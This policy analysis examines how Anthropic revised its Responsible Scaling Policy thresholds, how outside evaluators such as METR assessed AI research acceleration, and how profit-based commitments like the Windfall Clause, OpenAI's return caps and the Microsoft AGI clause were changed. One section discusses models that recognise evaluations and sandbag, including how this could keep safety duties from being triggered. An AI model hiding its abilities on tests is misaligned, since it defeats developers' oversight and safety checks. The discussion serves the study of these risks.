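| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower threshold: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: a model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | – |
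| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Harder to cross, because the entry-level test is gone |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or Anthropic sees or expects twice the progress it would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could accelerate further | Harder in some ways, easier in others |
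| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must seem likely | Harder to cross |

The entry-level threshold was becoming difficult to apply before Anthropic replaced it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out now took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the threshold.

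The timing does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding a duty, since it was rewriting the whole policy and had already done some of the work required if a model crossed the threshold. But the rewrite did change the test, because a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would have crossed the threshold under version 2.1 and might not under 3.0. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also contested Anthropic's case for low risk at the time, finding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

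Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy began as a clarification, after readers pointed out that version 3.0 could refer either to doubling the pace of AI progress or to doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the pace of progress. It said on its website that this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but its changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

The two readings differ greatly. In the example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. Researchers working twice as fast would probably fall well short of that, because they would still be waiting for chips. Anthropic therefore chose the more demanding reading, which requires the rate of progress itself to double. But it also allowed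 itself to count expected progress and to accept a plausible link to automation without proof.

These numbers, again invented, illustrate the July change. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI helped was 10 points a year on some index. Research has since become harder, so people alone would now manage 6 points, and automation raises this to 12. That meets the doubling test in version 3.1, because 12 is twice 6. Version 3.4 would require 20 points, twice the fastest pace before AI helped.

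Anthropic's reason is that automation might only be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, so progress could stay steady. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at a growing pace. The aim is coherent, but the change still moved the threshold. In the example, AI already accounts for half of all progress, and a company that relies on AI this heavily could be sabotaged by its own models even if progress isn't speeding up. A separate threshold covers part of that risk.

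Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons between April and July. Version 3.1 covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Version 3.4 requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds worldwide, but lowers the level of harm to one comparable to COVID-19. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant threat actors significant help without meeting the new definition. They would have met the old one only if that help could lead to catastrophes far worse than COVID-19.

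### The incentive not to find a crossing

A company that takes on more obligations when its model crosses a capability threshold has a reason not to find that the model has crossed it. Without lying, the company can choose a test on which the model is likely to stay below the threshold, give the model one attempt where an attacker would make fifty, or ask for more evidence whenever a result is unwelcome. Argentina had a similar conflict of interest when it owed bondholders payments that depended on growth statistics it produced itself. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, although it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

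The AI research threshold shows how much people can honestly disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was giving its research a large boost, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

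METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

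METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

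If the main estimate is read loosely as odds, it implies about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. That would clearly count as a crossing if Anthropic had to rule one out, but not if it had to find that a crossing was more likely than not. Version 2.1 used the stricter approach of ruling crossings out, whereas under version 3.4 the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been met.

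On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both judgements can be right because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress.

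Anthropic's declaration that it had crossed the threshold is some evidence against the cynical view, because outsiders could not have proved the crossing. But the declaration did not add much to Anthropic's burden. The company had already adopted several of the required measures as goals, and had launched its ambitious security projects in the spring. Staying silent was also risky, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it made the declaration. Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A crossing that automatically required an expensive delay would be a better test of the incentive problem.

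Outside evaluators help, but they depend on the developer for much of what they know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. For an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit that summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also have vetoed the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

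### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested could hide a harmful tendency it would show in ordinary use, or deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation for August that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Version 3.4 also allows for the possibility that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

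For capability thresholds, the problem is mostly with low scores, which could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is holding back. A high score is still informative because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

Suppose 30% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. A model that passes then has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models that would have been caught recognise the test and underperform enough to pass, that chance rises to about 21%.

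When a model might underperform on capability tests, the effect on a safety policy depends on the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model has not crossed a threshold, its evidence is weaker and it should apply safeguards more often. If the developer must apply safeguards only after showing that the model has crossed the threshold, underperformance can prevent that duty from ever arising, and the company may honestly believe it is complying with the policy.

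Measuring the pace of research partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on any one model's performance in a staged test. But these measures lag behind the research itself. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. The measures also rely on benchmarks, and The Next Web notes that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements because its models have reached the top of the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

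### Training compute and fixed dates

Developers could avoid some of these arguments by using cruder triggers, such as the computing power used to train a model. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much it will use, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming on tests. An auditor can also check the figure against chip records and electricity bills.

Computing power becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, after three years a developer can match an old model with one twenty-seventh of the computing power. The new model could then fall below a fixed limit that the old one exceeded. Effective compute corrects for better methods, but the developer has to estimate the correction, which makes it harder to verify than raw computing power.

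Dates are even easier to check, since anyone can see whether a Risk Report is six months late. But a date has no connection to what a model can do, and a fixed interval covers more change when progress speeds up.

Anthropic has mostly used crude triggers to decide when to test. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy kept the 2023 trigger of a fourfold rise in effective compute, but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The company measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure, and it lengthened the interval because the old one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

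A crude trigger could also impose the safeguards themselves, with an exemption for models that an outside evaluator clears. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute limit would have to fall by two thirds annually to keep covering equally capable models. Outsiders could easily check a published schedule, but over time it would cover many small, specialised models that pose no serious danger, and somebody would have to pay to clear each one.

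## Profit and AGI thresholds as triggers

Profit is another trigger that outsiders can check fairly easily, because companies already pay accountants to measure it. A promise to share money also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous. But a company has some control over how much profit it reports, and a profit threshold can be so far off that the parties rewrite the promise before reaching it. OpenAI changed two such promises before reaching either threshold. They were its cap on investors' returns and a clause in its contract with Microsoft about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.

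### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, sets out a detailed plan for sharing extreme profits. Under its sample schedule, the amount a company owes each year depends on its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The rates work like income tax brackets.

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company gives away |
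|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If gross world product were $100 trillion, a round number used for illustration, a company whose profits equaled 2% of it would earn $2 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion. The total would be $209 billion, or about 10.5% of its profits. A company whose profits equaled 1% of gross world product would owe only $9 billion, less than 1% of its profits.

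These thresholds are very high. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the 0.1% line, the state oil producer Saudi Aramco, and none in history that had reached 1%. They tied the threshold to world output because AI might make the whole economy grow much faster, so that a profit that looks like a windfall today could become fairly ordinary.

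The low 1% rate has a legal purpose as well as a practical one. A company that has made small payments for years will struggle to convince a court that it never meant the contract to be binding. The small payments also give the recipient some practice at spending the money before the sums become huge.

That recipient is a separate organisation, which the report calls a distributor. The distributor signs the contract with the company, so it clearly has the right to sue if the company doesn't pay. The report leaves most of the distributor's design open, but suggests, for example, that the public might elect some of its leaders or that individuals might have a right to challenge their decisions in court.

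### Why directors may lawfully sign

Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, so they can't simply give its money away. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow reasonable corporate gifts. As a guide, they use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which was 10% of taxable income when the report came out. The company in the example above would go slightly over that limit, and a more profitable one well over it.

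O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg later exercised the options for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

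"The Windfall Clause" estimates the clause's cost for a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Using a 10% discount rate, the paper puts the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Its formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still tiny compared with $488 billion a year.

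The result depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and far away. If the same payments had a 20% chance of starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $414 billion, and directors could hardly defend that as a modest gift. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved. Those prospects have improved a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

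The report describes signing the clause as a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions, but its legal argument requires signing to be cheap, which makes the signature a weak signal.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer a related objection, that a promise which costs companies so little can't be worth much to the public. They argue that some of the benefits don't require a windfall. For example, people might worry less about losing their jobs to AI if they knew they would receive a share of any extreme profits. This is reasonable, but it works only if people believe that the company would pay.

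### How a company might avoid paying

The simplest way to avoid the commitment would be to book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed it. To prevent this, the report proposes binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. Paying the money to shareholders first wouldn't legally avoid the commitment either, because dividends don't reduce reported profits, and a company may pay them only from what is left after allowing for its debts, including a binding debt to the distributor. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the proposal under English law, also finds that dividends are not a problem.

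Reinvestment is harder to deal with, because an AI company that spends everything it earns on training its next model may report no profit while becoming steadily more valuable. The sample schedule limits the incentive to do this, since the total bill rises smoothly and hiding one more dollar of profit never reduces it sharply. But above the 1% line, each dollar a company spends on itself still reduces its bill by 20 cents.

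O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the duty on the company's stock market value instead. Managers can't easily lower that value without upsetting shareholders, but under this rule the company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

A company could also sell its best technology to a buyer that had not signed, but the report argues that this would be a bad deal for the seller. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion, of which the seller's shareholders would keep $1 trillion after paying the distributor. The sale price also counts as profit, so the distributor would take its share of that, and any price below $3 trillion would leave the shareholders worse off than keeping the technology would.

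This argument assumes that everyone knows what the technology is worth. Suppose the company sells the technology early, for $500 billion, while its prospects are still doubtful. If world output is $100 trillion and the company has no other profits, it owes the distributor $4 billion. If the buyer later earns $2 trillion a year, the distributor gets none of it, although it would have received $209 billion a year if the original owner had kept the technology and earned the same amount. The seller's shareholders could even take payment in the buyer's shares and still enjoy much of the windfall.

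### What a court could do about it

The law seems weakest in the case of an early sale of this kind. *England & Wales & Windfalls* treats the lack of useful remedies as the clause's most serious problem, and one that is not easy to fix.

English courts usually award damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. When the loss is only a lost chance, the judge has to estimate how likely it was, and ignores it if it seems too speculative. Suppose an early sale deprives the distributor of a 20% chance of payments worth $1 trillion, a loss of $200 billion. A judge who puts the chance at 2% would award $20 billion, and one who finds it too speculative would award nothing. A company that understood this could break the contract, pay the damages, and still come out far ahead, which lawyers call efficient breach.

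The distributor could instead ask the court to order the company to do what it promised. English courts don't normally make such an order if money would be an adequate substitute, if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer. All three could easily apply here.

The problem is smaller after the trigger occurs. Once the accounts show a year's profits, the amount due is an ordinary debt, and a creditor suing for a debt doesn't have to prove how much it lost. So the clause is most vulnerable in the years before the windfall, when the company owes little and has the most freedom to rearrange its affairs.

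Lawyers could strengthen the contract in several ways, none of them certain to work:

- The parties could let a panel of experts set the damages, though the company would push for experts who doubted that a windfall was coming.
- They could agree in writing that a windfall is a realistic possibility. A court might then strike this out as a disguised penalty.
- The distributor could give something in return for the promise, which would at least make a court order possible.
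- The company could promise shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order the transfer of something that the distributor can't buy elsewhere.

American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts, which helps against tricks that the drafters didn't foresee. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that English courts have traditionally been hostile to such duties. It recommends stating the clause's purpose at the start of the contract and banning specific manoeuvres. For example, a company might have to give a day's notice before handing its technology to another firm in exchange for shares, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop it.

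The same analysis describes a milder risk under competition law. If many developers signed and publicised it, a British regulator might treat the clause as an arrangement among competitors to weaken competition. The contracts would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The analysis describes this as unlikely but recommends that companies not publicise their signatures loudly. Signing quietly would, however, earn them less goodwill from employees and the public, which is one of the main reasons to sign.

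### Who controls the money

Some critics think the clause could intensify a race between developers by giving their leaders more to win. An executive who owns 3% of a company with $2 trillion in profits has a claim to about $60 billion. If that executive could also direct the $209 billion donation, they would control more than four times as much money. Someone who wanted power more than personal wealth might then race harder.

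Under the original proposal, the executive would not have this control, because the money goes to an independent distributor. Critics answer that a real company might set up a friendly trust and fill its board with allies. All the shareholders could instead direct the money in proportion to their holdings, but those who already give to charity could count the payment towards what they would have given anyway, so the clause might change very little. It's also not obvious that venture capitalists would spend the money better than chief executives. The objection is therefore much weaker if the company has to name a truly independent recipient when it signs than if it can choose one later.

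### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary under its nonprofit parent. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. This rule was much steeper than the Windfall Clause, because the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps rather than a fifth or a half.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure without the caps. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, estimated that the nonprofit would have received roughly 9–19% of the company under that plan, based on a rumoured figure of $30 billion. OpenAI then held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and OpenAI announced the final deal the next day.

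The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It receives these shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it receives more of them the further the price is above that level.

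Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, gave the company's reasons for the deal in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He wrote that it simplified OpenAI's structure and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". OpenAI adds that it can now raise the capital it needs and that all its shareholders hold the same ordinary type of stock. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

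Critics have focused on what the nonprofit gave up. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI responded by pointing to the warrant, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not specified how much additional equity the warrant would bring, so outsiders cannot work out what the warrant is worth.

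### What the Foundation gave up

A rough comparison is still possible if we assume that investors and staff with capped returns would have been paid in full before the nonprofit received anything. The nonprofit's payout would then depend on the total of all the caps. The earliest investors, including Microsoft, were reportedly due at most about $100 billion, but others invested later, so the table uses two invented totals for everyone, $250 billion and $1 trillion. "Company value" here means the present value of everything OpenAI will ever pay its owners. The table ignores dilution of the Foundation's stake when OpenAI issues new shares.

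| Company value | Old terms, caps total $250bn | Old terms, caps total $1tn | New terms, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $250bn | Nothing | $130bn |
| $1.25tn | $1tn | $250bn | $325bn |
| $10tn | $9.75tn | $9tn | $2.6tn, plus the warrant |

The new terms are better for the Foundation if the company does moderately well and the caps were high. If the caps totalled $1 trillion, the two arrangements would be worth the same to the Foundation when the company was worth about $1.35 trillion, and the old terms would be better above that. In the bottom row, the Foundation gives up more than $6 trillion before counting the warrant.

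The warrant could make up only part of this. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 share price implies a company worth about $5 trillion, if the number of shares stays the same. If the Foundation has to pay that tenfold price for its extra shares, its total would be only $6.3 trillion when the company is worth $10 trillion, even with a warrant large enough to capture all the value above $5 trillion. The real warrant is presumably much smaller.

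The share price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year to rise tenfold in 15 years. OpenAI's valuation grew from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion in just over a year, though part of that growth came from new investment. If the share price had risen by the same proportion, it would have to grow by roughly 10% a year from now on to reach the tenfold mark.

The table leaves out uncertainty about the company's future value, which makes the old terms look worse for the nonprofit than they were. Suppose OpenAI was worth $500 billion in 2025 because it had a 10% chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Under the old terms, with caps totalling $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have had a 10% chance of receiving $4 trillion, an expected value of $400 billion. By comparison, its 26% stake was worth $130 billion. Owning everything above a threshold is worth more when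 the company's future is less certain.

This helps to explain why OpenAI described the deal as making the nonprofit rich while Mowshowitz called it a potential theft. The nonprofit exchanged a claim that might never have paid anything for shares that were valuable immediately. Whether it got a fair price depends on the total of the caps, the size of the warrant and the chance that OpenAI would be enormously successful. Its directors consulted independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but the nonprofit also controlled the company whose other investors gained from removing the caps.

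### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2019 that Microsoft would help sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" but would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording of this clause changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Although this definition works as a statement of ambition, it is a poor trigger for a contract worth billions of dollars.

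At first, OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI stood to gain from finding that it had crossed the threshold, because it would then owe Microsoft less. A developer under a safety policy has the opposite incentive.

The two companies later replaced the capability-based definition of AGI with a more measurable one based on profit, according to press reports that Willison quotes. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying this definition still involved judgement, because the systems had to be able to generate the profits but did not need to have done so already.

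By late 2026, the $100 billion profit threshold might have been surprisingly low. Investors who value a company at $1.25 trillion presumably expect it to earn far more than $100 billion over time. But they are also paying for systems that don't exist yet, while the reported definition covered only systems that OpenAI had already developed. OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued for years about whether those systems met the threshold.

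In October 2025, as part of the restructuring, they changed who would judge. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The same agreement made the declaration less important:

- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.
- Its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, would last until AGI.
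- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The panel addressed the problem that Townsend studied, in which one party reports the fact that determines what it owes. The panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI and had no stated power to raise the question itself, so it could catch a premature declaration but not a delayed one. That suited Microsoft, which feared an early declaration. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives OpenAI's revenue share as 20%, so if OpenAI had $50 billion in yearly revenue, reaching AGI a year sooner would have saved it $10 billion.

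On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

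Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement doesn't mention the clause by name, or what happened to the research rights that also depended on the panel. But AGI no longer affects the revenue payments or the exclusive licence, the main terms that had depended on it.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the new terms were simplicity, flexibility and greater predictability. These are believable, since a company planning data centres years ahead would not want its largest contract to depend on a dispute over the definition of AGI. Other business interests also played a part. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the related cloud deal. The new terms allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider.

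### Changing the terms before the trigger

OpenAI changed both promises before anyone had declared that the trigger had occurred. This probably happens to most distant profit thresholds at companies that keep needing to raise money. A cap on returns matters more to investors as the company's prospects improve, and new investors can refuse to invest until the company removes it. The company has to negotiate with them repeatedly before it reaches the threshold. A company that could fund itself from sales would have less need to reopen an old promise.

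The two cases differ in who took part in the negotiations. Microsoft and OpenAI were both parties to the AGI clause, and both gained from changing it. Microsoft no longer had to fear an early declaration of AGI, and OpenAI got a limit on its payments and the freedom to use other cloud providers. The public may have lost a little, because the clause was originally meant to keep the most powerful systems out of a commercial licence. But Microsoft had already secured rights to such systems in October 2025, so little of that protection remained by April.

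In the case of the profit caps, the public had more to lose and a weaker bargaining position. The nonprofit held the surplus for the benefit of humanity, but it could not easily bargain at arm's length with a company it controlled. The two attorneys general were the only outsiders in the negotiations with a duty to the public. The nonprofit's share rose from an estimated 9–19% in the first proposal to 26% in the final deal. The attorneys general may have helped raise it, but their effect is hard to separate from that of public criticism and OpenAI's own change of plan.

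A distributor under the Windfall Clause would have a stronger position, since it would be independent and the company could not change the contract without its consent. But it might still agree to a bad exchange. Its managers would be tempted to swap a remote claim on trillions for billions they could spend during their own careers, and the swap might even be fair by ordinary financial standards.

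But O'Keefe and colleagues intended the clause partly as insurance against a future in which a few companies own much of the world's wealth and many people can't find work. Someone who sells a fire insurance policy for its fair value still has no cover if the house burns down. The contract could therefore forbid any amendment that would reduce the payment in the extreme case, whatever the amendment offered in other cases. OpenAI's restructuring would have failed that test at a company value of $10 trillion. With either total for the caps, even the largest possible warrant would have left the Foundation with at least $2.7 trillion less than under the old terms.

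## How developers have revised their own safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not forbid amendments that would leave the public worse off in an extreme case. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though it does not need the trust's agreement. Anthropic must log the differences and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may first see a rule on the day it starts to apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps propose changes, also decides how to interpret the policy in doubtful cases.

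Some of Anthropic's more concrete promises are easier still to change. The policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, but names no one who must approve changes to it. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it could not reach it. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep the safeguard as described or report the change, usually in the next Risk Report.

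OpenAI and Google DeepMind also decide for themselves when to change their safety policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind says it expects to revise the protocols in its Frontier Safety Framework as it learns more. Under the 2025 versions of these policies, neither company needed an outsider's consent to make changes or promised the public any notice of them.

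### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. The table lists the main changes, many of which Anthropic describes in the policy's changelog.

| Version | Looser | Stricter or new |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests less often; the self-copying threshold no longer triggers ASL-3 | A threshold for AI research; a duty to show that models are below the thresholds |
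| 2.1 (March 2025) | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No implied promise to pause; security against states becomes a recommendation | Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | AI research threshold harder to cross in some ways | The same threshold easier to cross in others |
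| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | – | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for novel weapons requires a model to replace scarce experts | The same threshold covers less extreme catastrophes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI research threshold harder to cross; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

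Alongside the October 2024 version, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. The review found four lapses. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy.

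Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is probably true of the three-day delay. Outsiders could hardly have found most of the lapses, so the company deserves credit for reporting them. But it dealt with three of the four partly by changing the rule: it extended the testing interval from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous passage, and dropped the numerical margin because it had no reliable way to calculate one. Each change may have been sensible, but a party to a contract usually can't loosen a requirement on its own after failing to meet it.

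The same version weakened the 2023 policy's most measurable trigger for ASL-3, the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic no longer believed that abilities at this level called for ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

Two policy changes in 2025 came shortly before the duties they affected took effect. In one, in March, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each next safety level in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards two months later.

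The second change, on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect a model's weights from theft. Its scope had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic activated the standard the same month.

Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger of many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft by an employee. This argument is fair, but it would have been just as fair a year earlier. Karnofsky (2026) later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people had believed Anthropic was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, a goal Karnofsky thought unrealistic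 in the time available. The amendment therefore settled the question by adopting a standard that the company could meet.

### What version 3.0 changed

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this language, which had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short.

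Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also removed the future safety levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, notes that the old policy had specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, although it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The old policy had required security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model at later levels, and version 3.0 changed this to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do a junior researcher's job, it would produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without an explanation.

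Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel for staff, and a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. The review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could find the company fully compliant even if its safeguards were inadequate.

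Anthropic's two main additions were the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, and internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must assess the overall danger and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way. The Roadmap sets dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

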